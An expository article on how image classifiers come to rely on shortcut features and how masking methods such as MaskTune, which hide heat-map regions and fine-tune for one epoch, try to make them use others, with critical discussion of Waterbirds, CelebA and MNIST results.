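# Masking learned features to make a model find others, without group labels

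## Why trained networks rely on one feature, and how this is measured

Masking methods train neural networks that depend on a single cue to use others. They find the parts of the input or network that a trained model already uses, hide or suppress them, and then continue training so that the model has to predict the label some other way. MaskTune (2022), a typical example, fine-tunes an image classifier for one epoch on masked images. These methods are attractive because nobody has to identify the misleading cue in advance.

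Suppose we train a network to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels, and most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. Both the animal and the ground under it predict the label, so the network can score well using either. Ordinary training does not favour the animal. If the ground is easier to learn, the network may rely on it and label a cow on a beach as a camel.

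Real datasets contain many such pairings. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists several from earlier work: most images labelled "butterfly" in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, also show flowers, and most images of the tench, a freshwater fish, show an angler holding it. In one case, networks trained to recognise pneumonia relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their chest X-rays.

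A *feature* is a property of the input that a model can use to predict the label. A *core feature* is part of what the label means, such as the cow's shape. A *shortcut*, or spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data but may not do so when the model is used. The *dominant feature* is the one a trained model relies on most, and can be either a core feature or a shortcut.

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

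$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its label and $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong or unsure predictions, usually the cross-entropy loss. No term in the formula depends on why a prediction is correct. If 95 of every 100 cows stand on grass, a network that predicts from the ground alone has already removed most of the loss.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) compares such networks to Hans, a horse that became famous in 1904 for tapping out the answers to sums but was actually responding to unconscious signals from its trainer. Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, care about the same problem. Training can only reward agreement with the intended goal on the training examples, so a system may learn a proxy that agrees with the goal there but departs from it elsewhere.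 A classifier that relies on a shortcut is a small example of this, and an experimenter can plant the shortcut by hand and measure how much the classifier depends on it.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy is a poor way to measure this. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides the data into *groups*, one for each combination of label and shortcut value. Two animals and two kinds of ground make four groups. The table gives invented counts for a test set of 1,000 pictures and a network that relies mostly on the ground.

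| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 5 | 20.0% |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 468 | 98.5% |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 7 | 28.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95.0% |

An overall score of 95% looks respectable, and it hides a group in which four pictures out of five come out wrong. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, here 20%:

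$$\min_{g} \; \Pr\left[f(x) = y \mid g\right]$$

A network that got 90% right in every group would score five points lower than this one on average accuracy but seventy points higher on worst-group accuracy. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires *group labels*, annotations of which group each example belongs to, at least for the test data. The measure is also noisy when the smallest group is small. If that group has 25 pictures, a single one can change the score by four points.

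### Simplicity bias

The dominant feature is very often the easiest one, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. This is hard to test because "easy" has no clear meaning for a photograph. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by building data in which each feature is a single number with a measurable complexity. That complexity is the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. A linear feature, with one class above zero and the other below, needs one piece. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes occupy five alternating bands, so the boundary needs four pieces. Either kind of feature alone is enough to predict the label perfectly.

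Their basic dataset has 50 features, one linear and the rest 5-slab. After training a network on it, they randomised one or more features at a time by replacing their values in each test example with values drawn independently of the label, which removes any information those features carried about it. They left everything else unchanged. If performance falls to chance, the network depended on the randomised features, and if it stays the same, the network was not using them.

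Shah and colleagues scored the networks by AUC, which measures how well the outputs rank one class above the other (1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Randomising the linear feature lowered the AUC to 0.5 for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, while randomising all the slab features at once left it at 1.0. The raw outputs of the fully connected networks they examined also hardly changed, so these networks were about as confident as before on inputs with 49 of 50 features scrambled. When the number of complex features was raised to 249, alongside a single linear feature, a network with 2,000 hidden units still used only the linear one.

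The same result held for images. Each image in this test joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph, with a zero and a car in one class and a one and a truck in the other. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, reached 100% accuracy from the digit alone, and scrambling the photograph did not change their accuracy. The photographs also predicted the class well. GoogLeNet, another of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy with the photographs alone.

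The most important control for masking is one in which Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature from the data. Networks trained on the same number of examples then used the harder slab features and reached 100% accuracy, which shows that the presence of the linear feature had kept networks from learning to use them. This result strongly supports masking, but under more favorable conditions than practice allows. The experimenters knew which feature to delete, could delete it completely, and trained without it from the beginning. A masking method has to find the feature first, may hide only part of it, and usually starts from a network that already depends on it.

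Simplicity bias can also lower accuracy when training and test data come from the same distribution. In another dataset, the linear feature predicted the correct label only 95% of the time, while each 7-slab feature always did. Fully connected networks still relied only on the linear feature and reached about 95% test accuracy. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this. Neither ensembles of separately trained networks nor adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause errors) removed the bias on these datasets.

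All of this evidence comes from data built to contain clean, separable features, so it may not apply to real photographs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) introduced a geometric test that needs no list of features and so applies to any dataset. A model passes if its output depends on only a few directions in the space of inputs, and a second model, trained on what is left after removing those directions, still classifies well. They proved that infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer pass this test after training on a broad class of data. The proof assumes that the features are independent of one another once the label is fixed, that exactly one of them separates the classes linearly by a sufficient margin, and that training converges. They also found the pattern in networks trained on ordinary images, including Waterbirds,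 a set of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. The proof does not cover deep networks, for which the theory of training is much less developed.

### How the easy feature holds the others back

An easy feature might simply arrive first, with the harder ones following later. *Gradient starvation* is an explanation of why they often fail to follow. Under cross-entropy loss, each example pulls on the parameters in proportion to how far the prediction still is from certainty. With two classes the size of the pull is $1/(1+e^{m})$, where the margin $m$ measures how strongly the network's output favours the right label. An example with a margin of 0 pulls with weight 0.5. Once the easy feature has raised the margin to 5, the weight is below 0.007, and any gradient that could teach the network a harder feature has to come from these same examples. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural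 Networks* (2018) introduced the term, for frequent features that slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki and colleagues gave it a formal definition. Let $s_1$ be the strength of feature 1 in the data and $z_2^*$ the fully trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

$$\frac{\mathrm{d} z_2^*}{\mathrm{d}(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

that is, if making the first feature stronger weakens the network's eventual use of the second.

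Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens in a linearised two-class model with two coupled features of unequal strength. They also produced it in an ordinary small network. They trained the network on points in a plane that only a curved line could separate, then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, and the network stopped using the vertical axis. Weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and longer training did not restore the curved boundary. They note that starvation does no harm, and may even prevent overfitting, if the dominant feature still holds when the model is in use.

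Linearised models leave out much of what makes neural networks learn features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a related result without linearising the network. Each input is a list of $d$ values, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are the same. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function, and neither value alone helps predict the label. The third value, the shortcut, equals the label in most examples and has the opposite sign in the remaining fraction $\lambda$. The other values are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. LaBonte and Muthukumar trained both layers together by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with a fresh batch of data at each step.

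Their proof tracks the weights through training. In a very short first phase, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's outgoing weight. The shortcut weights then grow geometrically. The XOR weights also grow geometrically, but they start much smaller, so the shortcut soon determines nearly every prediction. In the last and longest phase, the majority examples have large margins, so their gradients shrink and the growth of the XOR weights slows exponentially. Training stops at about the time when the network would have learned XOR without the shortcut. By then its accuracy is close to 1 on examples where the shortcut holds and close to 0 on the rest, and it approaches those limits as $d$ grows.

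The theorem needs small initial weights, a wide enough network and large batches. Its most restrictive condition is that the minority share, the fraction of examples that contradict the shortcut, shrinks faster than $1/\log d$. Only the last phase of the proof uses this condition, so for this model the shortcut still comes first when the minority share stays constant, but the proof no longer shows that the network learns only the shortcut. In simulations with $d = 100$ and a large enough minority share, XOR did catch up later in training. Some hidden units then carried XOR and others carried the shortcut, which the network never fully lost. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this simulation evidence preliminary.

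### Waterbirds and CelebA hair colour

Researchers have tested most methods for dealing with shortcuts on the same two image tasks, in the versions made by Sagawa and colleagues. For Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to say whether the bird is a waterbird (a seabird or waterfowl) or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each kind appears equally often on both, which leaves enough rare cases to measure. When Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy, they weight each combination of bird type and background by its share of the training set.

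CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces. The task is to predict whether the person has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender, since about 24% of the women and 2% of the men in the training set are blond.

| Task | Group | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 |
| | Landbirds on water | 184 |
| | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 |
| | Waterbirds on land | 56 |
| CelebA | Women, not blond | 71,629 |
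| | Men, not blond | 66,874 |
| | Women, blond | 22,880 |
| | Men, blond | 1,387 |

The counts come from Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They and Kirichenko and colleagues both list the Waterbirds rows with landbirds and waterbirds swapped; Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, state that waterbirds on land are the smallest group.

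In Waterbirds, the core feature and the shortcut occupy different pixels, so a mask can in principle cover one and spare the other. In CelebA, the hair has its own region, but signs of gender appear across the whole face and in the length and style of the hair. CelebA should therefore be harder for any method that hides regions of the image.

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on both tasks by ERM until they fitted the training data almost perfectly, including the rare groups. On Waterbirds test images, average accuracy was 97.3% and worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. So the networks had memorised the rare training examples without learning a rule that carried over to new ones. When they stopped training on Waterbirds after one epoch, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

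That last figure is consistent with the network learning the shortcut first. Fazla and Hashemi (2026) examined the order of learning directly in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. Every few epochs, they took training images of landbirds on land and separately fed a ResNet-50 the whole image, the bird alone and the background alone. The output for the background settled much faster than the output for the bird.

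However, the worst-group accuracy reported for ERM varies between papers. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% on Waterbirds using ERM with the same architecture, after choosing settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The size of a claimed gain over ERM therefore depends a good deal on which ERM result is used for comparison.

### Methods that work on groups

Masking methods compete with procedures that aim at worst-group accuracy more directly, and three of these recur as points of comparison.

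*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, uses a group label for every training example. In place of the average loss it minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss over the training examples in group $g$. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each training step by the weight of the example's group. Large networks can drive the training loss to nearly zero in every group, which leaves almost no difference between the worst-case objective and the average loss. With default settings on CelebA, Group DRO did no better than ERM. It needs strong regularisation, either a heavy penalty on large network weights or early stopping, to keep the network from fitting every training example.

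*Just Train Twice* (JTT) does without group labels on the training data. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, first train a network by ERM for a limited number of epochs, $T$, and collect the training examples that it gets wrong into an error set $E$. They then train a final network in which the examples in $E$ count $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$ times as much as the others:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i} w_i \, \ell_i(\theta)$$

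Here $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$, and the weight $w_i$ is $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$ for examples in $E$ and 1 for all others. If the first network has so far learned the shortcut and little else, its mistakes should be mostly examples where the shortcut misleads, such as waterbirds on land. The first stage has to be short because a network trained for longer may memorise these exceptions, which would leave the error set empty. Liu and colleagues use group labels only on a small validation set, where they choose $T$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$ by worst-group accuracy.

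*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR), from Kirichenko and colleagues, changes the least. It starts with a network trained by ERM and freezes everything except the last layer, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. It then refits those weights by logistic regression on a small dataset in which all groups are the same size. Only the examples in that dataset need group labels. Refitting takes minutes on one graphics processor, even for large ImageNet models. DFR depends on the network already containing the core feature but giving it too little weight in the final decision. This premise is in tension with the strongest results on simplicity bias.

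## Finding what to hide: heat maps, thresholds and what fills the gap

Like deep feature reweighting, *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) starts from a network already trained with ERM, but it changes the training images instead of the last layer. For each image, it finds the regions that contributed most to the network's prediction and sets those pixels to zero. It builds all the masks in one pass after ordinary training, then fine-tunes the same network on the masked images with their original labels. This works only if the masks fall on the dominant feature and cover enough of it.

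### From prediction to heat map

A convolutional network scans an image with many small filters. Each filter produces an activation map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. In the last convolutional layers, the filters respond to things as specific as parts of an object, and the maps still show roughly where those things are in the image. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, introduced a way to combine these maps into a heat map for a single class.

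Write $F^k$ for the activation map of filter $k$ and $s_c$ for the network's score for class $c$. Grad-CAM first computes how much $s_c$ would change if each number in $F^k$ rose slightly, and averages these gradients over the $Z$ positions in the grid:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial F^k_{ij}}$$

The heat map is the sum of the activation maps, each multiplied by its weight, with negative totals replaced by zero:

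$$A^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c F^k\right)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative values because those positions probably belong to other classes. The resulting map is coarse. For VGG and AlexNet, two older image networks, it has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. Computing the map takes only one run of the network forwards and part of a run backwards. A more direct test is to cover one patch of the image at a time and record how far the class score drops, but that takes a separate run for every patch. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the two approaches gave very similar maps on a picture of a cat and a dog.

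MaskTune uses a later variant, xGrad-CAM, although its paper credits the method to Selvaraju and colleagues. The variant changes only the weights. It counts each gradient in proportion to how strongly the filter responded at that position:

$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \frac{F^k_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} F^k_{ij}} \, \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial F^k_{ij}}$$

Suppose a grid has four positions, with activations 3, 1, 0 and 0 and gradients 0.8, 0.4, −0.6 and −0.6. The gradients average to 0, so Grad-CAM gives this filter zero weight in the heat map, even though the filter raised the class score wherever it responded. xGrad-CAM gives it a weight of ¾ × 0.8 + ¼ × 0.4 = 0.7. The two methods agree when the gradient is the same everywhere in the grid. This happens at the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, because the network averages each final grid to one number and feeds the averages directly into a linear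 classifier. MaskTune's Waterbirds and CelebA experiments use ResNet-50.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues chose xGrad-CAM because it is fast and gives denser heat maps than the alternatives, and they note that any other explanation method could replace it.

A heat map explains a particular class, and the MaskTune paper is inconsistent about which one. Its formula contains the true label $y$, but its text says that the map explains the class with the highest score, which is the network's prediction. The difference matters only for training images that the network gets wrong, and few of these remain after full training. Suppose the network labels a waterbird on land as a landbird because of the forest. A map for "landbird" highlights the forest, so the mask hides the shortcut. A map for "waterbird" would probably highlight the bird, so the mask would hide the core feature and leave the misleading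 forest in view.

### From heat map to mask

With $A_i$ for the heat map of image $x_i$ and $\tau_i$ for a threshold, the masked image is

$$\hat{x}_i = \mathbb{1}[A_i \le \tau_i] \odot x_i$$

The bracket is 1 where the heat map is at or below the threshold and 0 where it is above, and $\odot$ multiplies position by position. The heat map is coarser than the image, so MaskTune enlarges the pattern of zeros and ones to the image's size before multiplying. The multiplication sets the hottest regions of the image to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

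Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues set a separate threshold for each image, $\tau_i = \mu_i + k\sigma_i$, where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that image's heat map, and tried $k$ = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Hiding very little hardly changes the model's behaviour, while hiding too much can destroy so much of the image that even training accuracy becomes very low. They chose $k = 2$ because 0 and 1 removed a large part of the input and 3 removed almost nothing. They also tried using one mean for the whole training set, graded masks that dim regions without a cut-off, and hiding a fixed number of the hottest positions.

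An invented heat map of 16 cells, each with the value 0.1 or 0.9, shows how the rule behaves. It is simpler than any real map, where values change gradually.

| Threshold | Two cells at 0.9 | Four cells at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20, both hidden | 0.30, all four hidden |
| Mean + 1 SD | 0.46, both hidden | 0.65, all four hidden |
| Mean + 2 SD | 0.73, both hidden | 0.99, nothing hidden |
| Mean + 3 SD | 0.99, nothing hidden | 1.34, nothing hidden |

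MaskTune's setting hides both hot cells when there are two. When there are four, they raise the mean and the spread enough to push the threshold above 0.9, so the image goes into fine-tuning unmasked.

The actual values turn out not to matter. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the cells have a high value and the rest a low one, with a gap of $d$ between them. The mean lies $pd$ above the low value, and the standard deviation is $d\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The hot cells exceed the threshold only if

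$$d(1-p) > k\,d\sqrt{p(1-p)}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

A uniformly hot region is left unmasked once it covers half of the image for $k = 1$, a fifth for $k = 2$, or a tenth for $k = 3$.

Graded maps have no such sharp cut-off, because their peaks can exceed the threshold even when the warm region is large. But MaskTune's rule still never hides more than a fifth of a map's cells. This follows from Cantelli's inequality, which states that at most $1/(1+k^2)$ of any set of numbers can lie more than $k$ standard deviations above their mean, with $k = 2$ for MaskTune. If a network relies on a forest that fills most of the picture, the mask can hide only the hottest part of the forest.

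Other rules avoid this ceiling. To draw boxes around objects, Selvaraju and colleagues kept every position above 15% of the heat map's maximum. In the invented example, that threshold is 0.135, which would select the hot cells in both columns. But if the map has moderate values over a large area, masking with this rule could hide most of the image.

Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, measured how much of an object such masks cover in a related method. They hid the patches of ImageNet photographs whose heat-map score exceeded a fixed threshold, and compared the hidden area with the object's outline from a separate segmentation model.

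| Threshold | Share of image hidden | Share of object hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 39% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 80% |

The masks hid a larger share of the object than of the background, but at the settings that hid less than a fifth of the image, at least two thirds of the object stayed visible. The heat maps came from a method for transformers, so these figures may not apply to xGrad-CAM. But they are consistent with a known weakness of Grad-CAM, which usually highlights regions much smaller than the object, according to *Cluster-CAM* (2023). If the dominant feature is an object, a mask of this kind will often leave part of it visible.

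### Testing heat maps on Waterbirds

Covering enough of the hot region helps only if the model uses that region. Grad-CAM's weights linearly approximate everything the network computes after the chosen layer, and *Cluster-CAM* adds that xGrad-CAM is not guaranteed to avoid the problems gradients cause. In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether heat maps move as a model relies more on the background. They trained ResNet-18 networks on versions of Waterbirds in which between 50% and 100% of the training birds appeared on the matching background, then compared Grad-CAM heat maps for the test images with the known outlines of the birds.

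To compare a heat map $M_1$ with an outline $M_2$, they scale each so that its values add up to 1 and compute

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} (M_1)_{ij}\,(M_2)_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} \left(\frac{(M_1)_{ij} + (M_2)_{ij}}{2}\right)^2}$$

This score is 1 if the two are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. As the share of matching backgrounds rose from 50% to 100%, the average score for the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21%. The heat maps therefore moved off the bird as the networks relied more on the background, as MaskTune requires.

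Serianni and colleagues describe the two declines as almost exactly proportional, but in their own figures the score lost about two fifths of its value and the accuracy about three quarters. The formula gives a completely flat heat map a score of 0.5 when the bird fills a fifth of the picture, so a score of 0.42 does not mean that 42% of the heat lay on the bird. Scores at the low end of their range may come from maps that were no hotter on the bird than elsewhere.

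The test supports heat maps as an average measure of what a network uses when the core feature and the shortcut lie in different places. It provides weaker support for individual masks, because MaskTune applies a hard threshold to one training image at a time, and an average over thousands of test images can look right even if many single maps are wrong. Serianni and colleagues also used a version of Grad-CAM that marks evidence for either answer, while MaskTune's maps mark evidence only for the predicted class.

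The result on CelebA was less encouraging. Across 17 facial attributes with known outlines, such as hair, lipstick and glasses, there was no strong link between worst-group accuracy and how well the heat map matched the outline. The heat map for lipstick spread from the mouth to the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair, closely matching the one for gender, yet worst-group accuracy was moderately high.

### Shortcuts that a mask cannot isolate

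A heat map shows where in the image the model found the features it used, but not whether they were colour, shape or texture. Two features in the same place therefore look the same on the map, and a mask removes both.

Serianni and colleagues ran into this with glasses in CelebA. The labels for glasses and gender are only weakly correlated (0.26), but their heat maps overlapped heavily (a score of 0.86). The overlap could have meant that the network used gender to predict glasses, so they checked by training separate gender classifiers on faces with and without glasses. On faces with glasses, the heat for gender moved mainly to the mouth. This suggests that the original network had been using two different features in the same part of the face, the eyes for gender and the glasses for glasses, so a mask over the eyes would have hidden both.

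Hair colour, the usual CelebA task, has the same difficulty. A mask that hides the gendered length and style of the hair also hides its colour, so fine-tuning pushes the network to predict "blond" from the rest of the face. When Serianni and colleagues altered the training set to weaken the correlation between gender and hair, the overlap with the gender heat map shrank as the correlation weakened for wavy hair, but did not change for blond hair. They suspect that an unlabelled feature is correlated with both blond hair and gender, although heat-map overlap cannot show what that feature is.

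Some shortcuts are spread across the whole image. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues give the example of a camera or medical scanner that adds a nearly invisible tint to every pixel of some images, and they concede that MaskTune may not work in such cases. One reason is that if the heat is perfectly even, the standard deviation is zero, so the threshold equals the mean and no cell exceeds it. A better threshold would not help much, because any pixels left visible would still carry the tint. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues expect better results with textures, colours and local marks, such as those that imaging devices leave on X-rays. A background of forest or water is an intermediate case. It occupies a particular part of the image, but it is large and repetitive, so a small visible part may be enough to recognise it.

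### What fills the gap

Setting the masked pixels to zero also adds a patch of uniform colour that ordinary test images do not contain. The patch is black in a raw photograph, or an average colour if the software has first centred the pixel values. Its position can correlate with the label, because it comes from a heat map for the predicted class. If a network has recognised camels by the sand along the bottom of the picture and cows by the grass at the sides, images of camels get a patch at the bottom and images of cows get patches at the sides. The network can then use the patch's position as a new shortcut, which is available only in the masked training images.

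Xiao and colleagues tried filling the holes with patches from other photographs. They were fine-tuning CLIP, a large network pre-trained on images and captions, and wanted to keep its ability to cope with unfamiliar kinds of image. Their training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\big(g(f(x)),\, y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat{f}(x'),\, f(x')\big)$$

The first part is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the original image $x$, where $f$ is the network being fine-tuned and $g$ is its final classifier. The second part penalises differences between the internal features that $f$ and the frozen pre-trained network $\hat{f}$ compute for the altered image $x'$. MaskTune trains on altered images with their original labels, but Xiao and colleagues did not, because the hidden part may be what the label refers to.

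They hid either random patches, the patches with the least heat (mostly context), or the patches with the most heat (mostly the object). They either dropped the hidden patches, filled them all from one other image, or filled each from a separately chosen image. The table gives average accuracy on five test sets that differ from the ImageNet training data, including sketches, cartoons and objects seen from unusual angles.

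| Patches hidden | Dropped | Filled from one image | Filled from several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.2% | 52.7% | 51.9% |
| Least heat | 51.1% | 52.6% | 51.1% |
| Most heat | 51.9% | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Without any masking, the same two-part loss gave 51.3%, and ordinary fine-tuning gave 44.2%. So most of the improvement came from staying close to the pre-trained network, and masking added at most 1.8 points. Among the masked versions, filling the hidden patches from a single image gave 1.2 to 1.5 points more than dropping them, and choosing patches by heat gave 0.4 to 0.7 points more than choosing them at random.

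This is only indirect evidence that blank patches do harm. CLIP's image network here is a transformer, which takes an image as a set of patches, so patches could be dropped without leaving a blank area. Xiao and colleagues also had a different reason for refilling. Heat-map masks are imperfect, and a network can often still recognise an object from the parts the mask misses, so they used patches from other images to disguise those parts.

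The technique would need care in MaskTune because Xiao and colleagues' procedure does not control what the borrowed patch contains. Pasting a strip of water into a picture of a landbird would usefully break the link between bird and background, but a patch containing a waterbird would contradict the label MaskTune trains on.

### Masking words

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested MaskTune only on images and left text tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, to future work. The nearest attempt with text is *CHALLENGER* (Tomani and Cremers, 2022), which alters the inputs of classifiers that sort news articles by topic. These classifiers receive each word as a list of 100 numbers. *CHALLENGER* scores every number by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it in proportion to their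 contributions.

In each batch of training examples, the method lowers some of the numbers by a fixed amount in a quarter of the examples, raises some in another quarter, and leaves the other half alone. For each example it alters, it picks at random whether to change the most or the least relevant numbers. On full-sized datasets, the method starts from classifiers that have already finished training, as MaskTune does. Accuracy gains are reported for text, images and heart recordings, but the method was designed to prevent overfitting when data are scarce, and such gains do not show that a classifier has stopped using a shortcut. The method also treats each number separately, so it never hides a whole word.

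Hiding whole words would raise problems that mostly don't arise with images. Removing "not" from "not good" reverses the meaning while the label stays the same. A shortcut can also recur throughout a text. If a classifier has learned that reviews of a certain director's films are usually positive, a mask would have to cover every mention of the director's name, and probably the film titles too.

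## Fine-tuning for one epoch on masked images

After masking the training images, MaskTune trains on them only briefly. The full procedure of Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues has three steps:

1. Train a network by ERM on the original images until it fits them. Call the result $m_{\text{initial}}$.
2. Use heat maps from $m_{\text{initial}}$ to mask every training image once, keeping the original labels.
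3. Starting from the weights of $m_{\text{initial}}$, train for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on the masked images, at a low learning rate such as the one at which step 1 ended. The result, $m_{\text{final}}$, classifies ordinary unmasked images.

Step 3 involves much less training than step 1. In the experiment on handwritten digits, step 1 lasts 100 epochs, with a learning rate that starts at 0.01 and halves every 25 epochs, ending at 0.00125. One more epoch at that rate adds 1% to the number of weight updates and increases the learning rate summed over all updates by 1/375 of its step 1 total.

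Gradient starvation may explain why so little training can still change the predictions. An image that the network already classifies confidently has little effect on the weight updates, but if a mask hides the dominant feature and the margin drops from 5 to 0, the effect becomes about 75 times as large. Images whose masks miss the dominant feature keep their high margins and contribute almost nothing to the updates.

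### Keeping the old features

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that a larger learning rate or more than one epoch made the network forget the features it had learned by ERM. They report this in one sentence, without figures, but two effects could explain it. The masked images rarely show the old dominant feature in full, so the loss in step 3 barely penalises the network for losing it. The network also uses the same weights for several features, so an update that helps it recognise a cow's legs may disturb the filters that respond to the cow's head. This damage is limited over a few hundred small updates, but could erase the old feature if the updates are larger and more numerous.

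They want the final network to use old and new features together, partly because the method hides the dominant feature whether it is core or a shortcut. If the first network recognised cows by their heads, forgetting heads would mean losing a useful feature. A network that knows both the head and the skin texture can still recognise a cow when one of them is covered. They also point out that people use the background when they identify objects, so a classifier that ignored it completely would discard useful evidence.

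But a shortcut can still mislead a network that keeps it. When a cow stands against a plain wall, the grass is missing, and the cow's shape alone can decide the prediction. When a cow stands on a beach, the sand still raises the score for "camel", and the network is right only if the cow's shape raises the score for "cow" by more. One short epoch has to make the new feature strong enough to outweigh the shortcut.

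### What Proposition 1 proves

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. Let $C(m)$ be some measure of the complexity of a model $m$, and let $\mathcal{L}(m)$ be its average loss on the training data. They assume that training returns the least complex model that fits the data:

$$m_{\text{initial}} = \arg\min_m \; C(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}(m) = 0$$

Proposition 1 states that if $m_{\text{final}}$ also has zero training loss, then

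$$C(m_{\text{final}}) \ge C(m_{\text{initial}}).$$

The first round of training returned the least complex of the models it could have returned. $m_{\text{final}}$ was one of those models, so it must be at least as complex as the one returned.

The proposition is much weaker than the claim they introduce it with, that masking "will result in learning a more complex model that discovers new features". The proof never uses the masks, so the same inequality holds for any network that fits the training data, including one fine-tuned on randomly masked images. The inequality also allows equality, so the proposition would still be true if step 3 left the network unchanged.

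The proposition's assumptions are also doubtful. It assumes that training exactly minimises a measure $C$, which it leaves unspecified, whereas Shah and colleagues showed only that networks strongly prefer simple features. It also requires zero loss on the original images, but step 3 trains only on masked ones. A network that fits the masked images but not the originals could well be simpler than the first network. For example, if the position of the blank patch reveals the label, a network can fit the masked images using only that position.

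Even a real increase in complexity would not show that the network had found a core feature. It might have memorised individual images, or switched from using the sand to using the desert sky. And if the core feature was the easiest to learn, the more complex feature that replaces it may be a shortcut.

### Digits with a blue square

The case for MaskTune therefore depends on experiments. The simplest uses MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues divided the digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and put a small blue square in the top left corner of some pictures. The last column of the table gives the calculated accuracy of a classifier that uses only the square, answering "0–4" if it is there and "5–9" otherwise.

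| Images | 0–4 with square | 5–9 with square | Accuracy from the square alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 99% | 1% | 99% |
| Original test set | None | None | About 49% |
| Biased test set | None | All | 0% |

In the biased test set, the square always points to the wrong class. This is the harder kind of test, in which the shortcut contradicts the core feature.

MaskTune beat ERM by a wide margin on both test sets. As a control, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues masked a randomly placed square in each image, with sides between 2 pixels and half the image's width.

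| Method | Biased test set | Original test set |
|---|---|---|
| Random masking | 59.1% (± 9.3) | 91.0% (± 1.9) |
| MaskTune | 98.3% (± 0.3) | 98.5% (± 0.2) |

MaskTune's two scores are almost equal, so few of its predictions still depended on the square. The control shows that the benefit of training on masked images depends on where the masks are.

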